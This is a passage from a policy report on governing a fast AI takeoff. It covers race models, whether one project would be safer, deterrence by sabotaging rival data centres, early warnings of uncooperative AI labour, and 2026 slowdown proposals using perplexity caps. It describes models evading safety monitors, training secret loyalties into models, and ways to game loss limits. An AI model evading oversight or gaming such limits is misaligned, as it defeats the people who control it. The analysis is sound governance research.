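| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The last row describes a fast takeoff. At one doubling a month, a developer three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's capability, and one six months behind would have a sixty-fourth. This is why Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap. A leader three months ahead could stop for a month to test its successor and still have four times its rival's capability.

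But the calculation assumes that the follower stays three months behind as progress speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explains why that may be wrong and withdraws one of his arguments for that reason. A DSA, or decisive strategic advantage, is a lead large enough to allow world domination. Kokotajlo had argued that a 30-year technological lead might have been enough during the Industrial Revolution, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Companies often have leads that long already, and he thought one could plausibly keep its lead for a few years.

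He confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival picks up 10 new ideas a month, so it is three months behind. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the rival picks up 100 ideas a month and can close the same gap in nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need a lead of 300 ideas.

How far ahead the leader is in time depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares developers to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each developer relies on its own discoveries and keeps them secret, the distance between the cars grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly,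 and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

If progress becomes ten times faster, the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to about 11 days. A lead that has shrunk to nine days is then still worth a factor of about 1.8, the same as before. For a lead to be worth the factor of 8 in the table, the leader must produce most of its own progress and keep it to itself.

A fast takeoff inside one company might meet that condition, since the company's own AI would be making the discoveries. Pilz and colleagues also mention that the leader's better models could be better researchers and so increase its advantage. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He also agreed with a reader that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make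 secrets easier to keep.

One leak is enough to spread an idea. OpenAI accidentally published a post about training a small model, and other people soon used it to improve their entries in the NanoGPT contest. Rivals can also distil a leader's released products, so the more the leader sells during a takeoff, the more it helps them.

For controlled development, the lead in time matters as much as the lead in capability. Nine days of very fast AI work might equal three months of today's research, so AI could do plenty of safety testing. But people would still have only nine days to read the results and decide what to do.

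### Shortages, construction and export controls

Hardware could become scarcer instead of cheaper. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) on chips reports that demand continues to outstrip supply.

If the shortage also raised the price of phones and computers by 30%, the increase would mainly affect the last stage of the spread, when a capability reaches machines that people own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that leading performance became available on consumer hardware within a year. A shortage could lengthen that delay, but price rises of this size are small next to the software gains. If a shortage doubled the price of compute, the training run that falls to $1.35 million in three years would cost $2.7 million.

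Construction takes longer than buying chips. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait for computing capacity at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
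| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to construction time, though there are exceptions, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days. These delays protect a leader mainly from rivals that want to match its next model. They do little to stop someone from copying an older one, because once a training run costs less than $30 million, a developer can rent the chips almost immediately.

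Export controls target particular rivals. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. However, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia despite the controls.

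Chip controls have not given American developers a long lead, since the best open-weight model at the end of 2026 is Chinese and three months behind. Chinese developers might be even closer without the controls, and a shortage of chips would hurt them most in a takeoff, when compute determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But the controls don't affect a model whose weights are already public, because developers in any country can run it on the hardware they have.

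## Competition, and whether fewer developers would be safer

The leading developers are only months apart, so one may start a self-improvement loop that it would rather nobody started, because it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. People often call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Merging the developers would end the race between them, but the merged project would have no rival to check it.

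### A game with one decision

Some people at Conitzer's October workshop rejected the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Conitzer tested it with a small game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1 unit but causes both players expected damage r, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, measured in the same units. If both start, each suffers 2r.

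| Outcome | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both start | 1/2 each | −1/2 each | −2 each |
| Only one starts: payoff to that player | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only one starts: payoff to the other | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |

With r = 1/4, each player does better by starting, and both end up better off than if neither had started. With r = 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player still gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. With r = 3/2, starting leaves a player worse off even if the rival holds back.

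Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, so a self-interested player starts whenever r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is worse than if neither had started when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. According to Conitzer, most people at the workshop would have put r far above 3/2. If they are right and the damage adds up in this way, a developer that understood the danger would hold back even without an agreement.

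### Why "they will do it anyway" can come true

Two loops may not be twice as dangerous as one. At the other extreme, either every loop ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which. A second loop then adds no danger, so each player gets 1 − r if both start. With r = 3/2, the payoffs are:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| You hold back | −3/2 | 0 |

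If the other player holds back, you do better by holding back too. But if the other player starts, you will suffer the damage anyway, and by starting you at least get the gain. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. In one, neither player starts, and in the other, both do. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. If each player expects the other to start, both will.

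Whether a player should start depends on r and on how likely its rival is to start. Starting gives 1 − r whatever the rival does. Holding back gives −r if the rival starts and 0 otherwise, which averages −rp if the rival starts with probability p. Starting is therefore better when p is above 1 − 1/r. With r = 3/2, a player should start if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. With r = 10, it should start only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a much weaker excuse for someone who thinks the danger is extreme.

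Conitzer compares competing AI developers to two tenants in a house that may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but a tenant whose neighbour lights candles gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks both would most likely end up lighting candles out of habit, because they used to light tiny ones, which did no harm, and the shops now sell only large ones. In the same way, AI developers became used to everyone pushing ahead when the methods were less dangerous. Conitzer thinks people should be able to agree on the safer outcome, since both sides prefer it.

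He expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. With r = 3/2, it is still an equilibrium for both players to start as long as the second loop adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first. This condition is plausible if developers use similar methods, because their models would probably share many flaws.

### What the game leaves out

The game has a single moment of decision, whereas AI already does part of the research and takes over more of it each month. Conitzer notes that people could create a sharp decision by defining a red line, and that a loop may also go nowhere. Both players also know r and agree on it, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, points out that even developers trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If four developers believe r is 3 and a fifth believes it is 1/2, the fifth will start.

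Conitzer also assumes that a rival's success does a player no harm apart from the risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes instead that countries care about relative power, so each values its own capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's. In Conitzer's game, a player would then lose ψ whenever the other starts, and if both start, each would get 1 − ψ − 2r. With ψ = 0.8 and r = 1/4, that is −0.3, because the players' gains largely cancel out while the risk remains. The case in which both players were happy to go ahead therefore becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

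Rivalry can also make leaders accept more danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher than that.

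How much a country would lose by coming second therefore matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the loss from coming second, and racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, even a race that a country was sure to win would be worth only 0.85. If W was below 0.15, a country would rather be sure to lose a safe contest than sure to win a race. If losing meant domination by the winner, W would be close to 1 and racing would look much more attractive.

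### Racing to the precipice

Conitzer's players can only start or hold back, but real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

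A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses the same level:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster by x if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting safety when s × e/μ equals 1/n. With more teams, each wins less often, so the extra danger matters less to it, while the benefit of cutting safety stays the same.

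More knowledge also tends to raise the danger. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability is twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
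| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team knows its lead over the next one. It chooses a safety level equal to that lead divided by e, or full safety if the lead is at least e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A team that didn't know its rival was so close would have had less reason to take that risk.

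Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With the importance of capability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

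### Rivals that can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model each choose a safety level once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm's capabilities exceed it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest, without an agreement, if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

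In this model, even when firms hold back, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, then waits for that knowledge to advance or for its rival to catch up. Faster safety progress makes this restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide a new system until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals' progress usually raises the danger, because their teams cannot respond to each other and a team that learns a rival is close only takes more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same information to discourage cheating. A fast takeoff could bring back the one-off race if a feedback loop gave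 one developer a decisive lead before anyone else noticed.

Developers who are behind may be the most likely to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices were linked to falling behind and to unsafe moves by their opponent. These findings come from exploratory analysis rather than planned tests. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangers that everyone shares.

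*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of how racing affects the risk of catastrophe during an AI takeoff. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each laboratory considers only its own share of that loss when choosing its pace. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

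The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from another group's scenario. The model's own result is the gap between racing and a common pace, and that gap also depends on how quickly safety research makes later models less dangerous. In Gan's calibrated cases, adding laboratories raises the total risk, even when each laboratory slows down in response.

### The case for fewer developers

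These models give several reasons to want fewer developers. Developers that merge no longer race each other, and agreements are easier to reach among fewer parties. A merged project might also have a longer lead over everyone else, and it could use that time to be more careful, though how much a lead helps depends on how quickly rivals can copy the project's discoveries.

Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a successor model, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer. But if all five used methods with the same hidden flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and merging them would reduce the danger little. Merging might even increase the danger, because there would be no competitor whose researchers could discover the flaw.

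Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), labelled a rough research note, examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Merging would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition can also improve safety, since it gives companies reason to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

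Merging Western AI projects could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling compute would speed up the Western project and might lengthen its lead, giving it more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by pooling its own efforts, which would leave the gap unchanged. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the merged project. And if its founders had justified it as the way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder.

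Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and better access to government protection, so its weights would probably be harder to steal. But the weights would be far more valuable, which could provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If the project grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would also have more employees and buildings to secure. Forethought thinks merging is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and other less capable thieves than from China.

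### One group with too much power

Forethought's main worry about a single project is the power it would give the people who run it. This danger doesn't depend on misalignment, because a model that does exactly what its controllers want could help them take over a country.

Coup plotters have traditionally needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running. Many of these people may refuse or warn others. In its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argued that AI could replace enough of them for a small group to seize power.

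A single project would make this easier. Its leaders could keep the best models to themselves, because no competitor would be pushing them to sell. They could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve a particular person while it appeared to serve everyone, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover this. The project would also work closely with the government, leaving fewer independent institutions able to resist either of them.

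Everyone outside the project might lose access to powerful AI even without a coup. A monopoly has much less reason than competing companies to sell better products to more people at lower prices. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. A government could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought asks what would stop an extremely powerful project from ignoring these policies. Competition between developers would put pressure on them even if no one enforced a rule, because a company that ignored its competitors would lose customers.

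Separate projects could create the same problem if self-improvement put one of them far ahead. Forethought suggests limiting that lead by requiring the leading project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. The leader could also be required to offer everyone cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Selling the weights would reduce one danger but create another, because the developer would lose control over those copies.

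Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. But Forethought is more confident that nobody should be sure either way.

### How rival states might respond

In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that if such a project was not cautious and secure enough, it could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

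Hendrycks and colleagues think it would also provoke China. Satellites could easily spot a huge desert compound full of AI chips. China's leaders would have to fear that the project might succeed and give the United States lasting dominance, or fail and release an AI nobody could control. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use this fear as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could escalate in steps:

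1. spy on the developer's staff and facilities
2. secretly damage training runs or tamper with the weights
3. openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberattacks
4. strike data centres or power plants with physical weapons
5. threaten other targets or widen the conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. But they want states to make the arrangement more stable by saying clearly what would trigger each step, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

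Mowshowitz doubts that deterrence would arise so easily. He argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that it would require every major power to take superintelligence seriously, believe its rivals did too, and expect them to act. States have often failed to stop others from building nuclear weapons, which are much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project. Sabotage might also become harder once AI does more of the work and checks for errors. Even if sabotage succeeded, he questions what a few months of delay would achieve.

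A delay of a few months could erase the leader's advantage if it was only three months ahead. But rivals have to notice the danger first. Deterrence works best against a project that needs a huge new data centre. A software takeoff could happen within weeks on chips that a company already uses for ordinary work, leaving nothing visible by satellite.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but expects it to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. Better security, which a developer needs to prevent theft of its model weights, could therefore make the standoff more dangerous.

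A project shared between governments might avoid some of the competitive pressure, because each member would have less reason to fear what the others were building. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores this idea. A shared project would not remove the danger of concentrated power, since someone would still have to decide what the system did.

### Responses that need no central controller

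EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, points out in a blog post that anyone able to halt all AI development would have enormous power. The group proposes an early-warning system for loss of control. People everywhere could share the warnings and act on them without any single body having to control the industry. For example, customers could stop using a dangerous product, and local governments could disconnect it from essential services.

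To see whether such warnings are possible, EleutherAI modelled the AI labour that builds new AI as a mix of cooperative work, which makes the next generation easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes it harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative work also accidentally produces some uncooperative systems. Under the model's central assumptions, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. The result is sensitive to those assumptions, and halving the rate of accidents lowers the share to just under 10%.

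In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, which gives people some warning. But for every safe path there is a dangerous one that looks almost the same. The warning may also be short, because in the fastest failures uncooperative behaviour reaches 20% about five months after AI labour begins to contribute as much as human labour. EleutherAI does not claim to have built a reliable warning system, but it thinks a good one could complement central control or replace part of it.

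Open publication is another decentralised response. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. None could get ahead, so the prize for winning would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, and each would bear the full danger of what it added. In reality, Gan notes, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and their discoveries also reach foreign rivals. Publishing the methods behind a dangerous model would also help careless developers, including any who joined the race later.

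A decentralised response works best when many people can each reduce the danger a little, and poorly when one developer's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, organisations can protect their own computers against a hostile AI, but they cannot make another developer test its next model.

### Which facts would decide

Whether a single project would be safer depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If a single project halved the chance of losing control but made it 5 percentage points more likely that someone would seize power, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing control had been above 10%. Forethought's note puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain its greater concern about a coup. Under the same assumptions, someone who put that chance at 50% would favor a single project.

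The value of a lead depends on how much time safety work needs. If developers could make a successor model safe with two extra months of work, a project three months ahead could do that work without losing its lead. If they needed five years, no likely Western lead would be long enough, and merging Western companies would do little good without a deal with China. A single project therefore helps most when alignment is hard enough to need extra time but easy enough to finish within the lead. China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so that range is narrow unless merging lengthens the lead considerably.

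China's reaction could be decisive. If China lacked the chips to speed up, a merger might bring the longer lead its supporters want. Forethought lists this among the things that would change its mind, along with evidence that governments cannot secure several projects or cannot regulate a race between companies.

Researchers could also test whether developers' failures are independent by giving models from different companies the same safety tests and checking whether they fail the same ones. If they mostly do, five developers offer little more protection than one against a flawed successor model, although they would still divide the power that a successful model brings.

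Forethought expects the choice between one project and several to matter less than how well either arrangement is designed. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate companies could need a common body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs let someone stop a dangerous training run without giving them sole use of the resulting models.

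## Agreements to slow down or cap capability

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for ways to slow AI development jointly, because a developer that stops alone mainly gives its lead to a rival. An agreement would extend control from one developer to all the developers that matter. Its members would have to decide what triggers it, what to measure, how to check on each other, who judges disputes and what ends it.

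### The proposals of 2026

In 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the development of superintelligence would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail. Their reasons were that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and that more people are trying to build it. Falling costs are a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a delay of a year or two while only a few companies can afford the work.

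In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under its conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. A week later, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

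The calls became more urgent in September. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* describes a 6 September essay in which Pachocki doubted that developers could safely keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety commitments that were still voluntary. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, days after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could threaten humanity. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* quotes Amodei as adding that people "must make wise use of the time we gain".

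On 28 September, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper on the same danger. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group considered such an explosion far from certain, but asked for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work. Amodei wanted development to slow down, whereas this group mainly wanted governments to be ready to slow or stop it.

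The US government took a milder approach that week, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for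 Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In their view, people could lose control even if premise 3 were false.

The same day, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's plan would include governments that the company proposals leave out, but it sets no limit on capability.

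| Proposal | What it would limit | When development could go on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | All development at the frontier | For the members to specify |
| Amodei | Use of a new model for AI research | After a set number of days |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Pretraining loss and other measurements | After a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | How far AI surpasses people | Once the developer shows adequate safeguards |

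### What sets it off

An agreement can take effect on a fixed date, after an incident, or when a measurement passes a threshold. A date is unambiguous but unrelated to how dangerous the models are. An incident gets people's attention, as the Hugging Face break-in did at OpenAI, but in a fast takeoff the first serious incident may come too late. A threshold can give warning if the members choose a good measure and apply it to unreleased models inside companies, where a self-improvement loop would run.

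The parties to an agreement also have to decide who must stop when a model reaches the capability threshold. If each developer stops only when its own model reaches it, followers keep going until they have caught up, so they will prefer this rule. Leaders will prefer that everyone stop when the first developer reaches it, because they then keep their lead for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

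*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Amodei's essay left open how to measure the pace of AI. Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, if it gave the next three tokens in the text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the product of these is 1/64. The typical probability is the cube root of that, 1/4. The perplexity is its inverse, 4, which means the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens.

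A better model that gave each of the three tokens a 50% probability would have a perplexity of 2. The pretraining loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which is easier to predict than prose. The table converts the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

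| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

If surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, as Pachocki thinks, then loss, a single number that measures prediction error, could track general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test. It would also be interpreted the same way whether people or AI did the research. Lorica adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

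A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over limits on training compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Better software had reduced the compute they needed. A cap at 10^26 calculations would have missed those models, whereas perplexity improves whether the gain comes from chips or from software.

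On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross it only after a definite advance in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would have to agree quickly, because at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

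### What perplexity misses

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss values with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Faisal reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
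|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A cap set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but a model can still be capable if its loss is high. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on OpenAI's graph. A cap just below GPT-4's level would hardly have affected OpenAI while it developed reasoning models.

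Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as useful, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite as soon as a Z appears.

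Milder cheating would be harder to spot. The owner of a model with a loss of 0.69 could train it to give a one-in-a-billion probability to a harmless symbol that makes up 1% of the test. Each appearance of the symbol would then have a loss of 20.7, which would raise the model's average loss by about 0.2, to about 0.89. That is close to GPT-4's loss, but the model would still have every ability its owner cares about.

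Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to see whether hidden ability comes back. Larsen and colleagues think these checks would catch the blatant cases. But a company might have honest reasons to change what it trains a model to predict, and then it would be hard to tell whether it had cheated.

Even honest developers can report different losses per token because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one cuts the file into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a comparison that ignores this would make its models look much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting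 for this is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference, provided that all developers used the same test.

Kaplan's remaining objection is the most serious for the argument about control. If an agreement limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for rewards, and evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. A cap on pretraining might therefore slow the loop (premise 2) but make the successor's aims less reliable (premise 3).

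Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems despite the cap. They would still support the cap, because a flawed standard can be improved and they think AI needs to slow down now.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, which included "other measurements". Kaplan wants developers to also track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

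### Measuring the loop instead of the model

Ord suggests that governments require developers to report their generation times, which would show how fast the loop is running. Generation time is how long people have to examine one model before it helps to build the next, whereas perplexity shows how far a developer has got. If a developer reported that its generation time had fallen from twelve weeks to six and then to three, governments would have good reason to worry even if each model were only slightly better than the last.

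Developers can record generation times without publishing their methods, and the figures don't depend on how a company splits text into tokens. But someone has to define what counts as a generation, because a company might retrain a model a little every week and report only the quarterly training run. Ord wants separate figures for the main run and for later training, which would make this harder to hide.

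Amodei's waiting period would directly set a minimum generation time. Developers would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. With a wait of 60 days and a training time of 30, the loop could run only about four times a year, even if AI could design a successor in an afternoon. The previous model could continue doing research during the wait, so progress would continue at the older model's pace. The rule would therefore slow progress less than it would limit acceleration, which is what makes a fast takeoff hard to handle.

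To enforce the wait, an outsider would have to see which models the staff use and what they use them for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes something close to this. The company proposes to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

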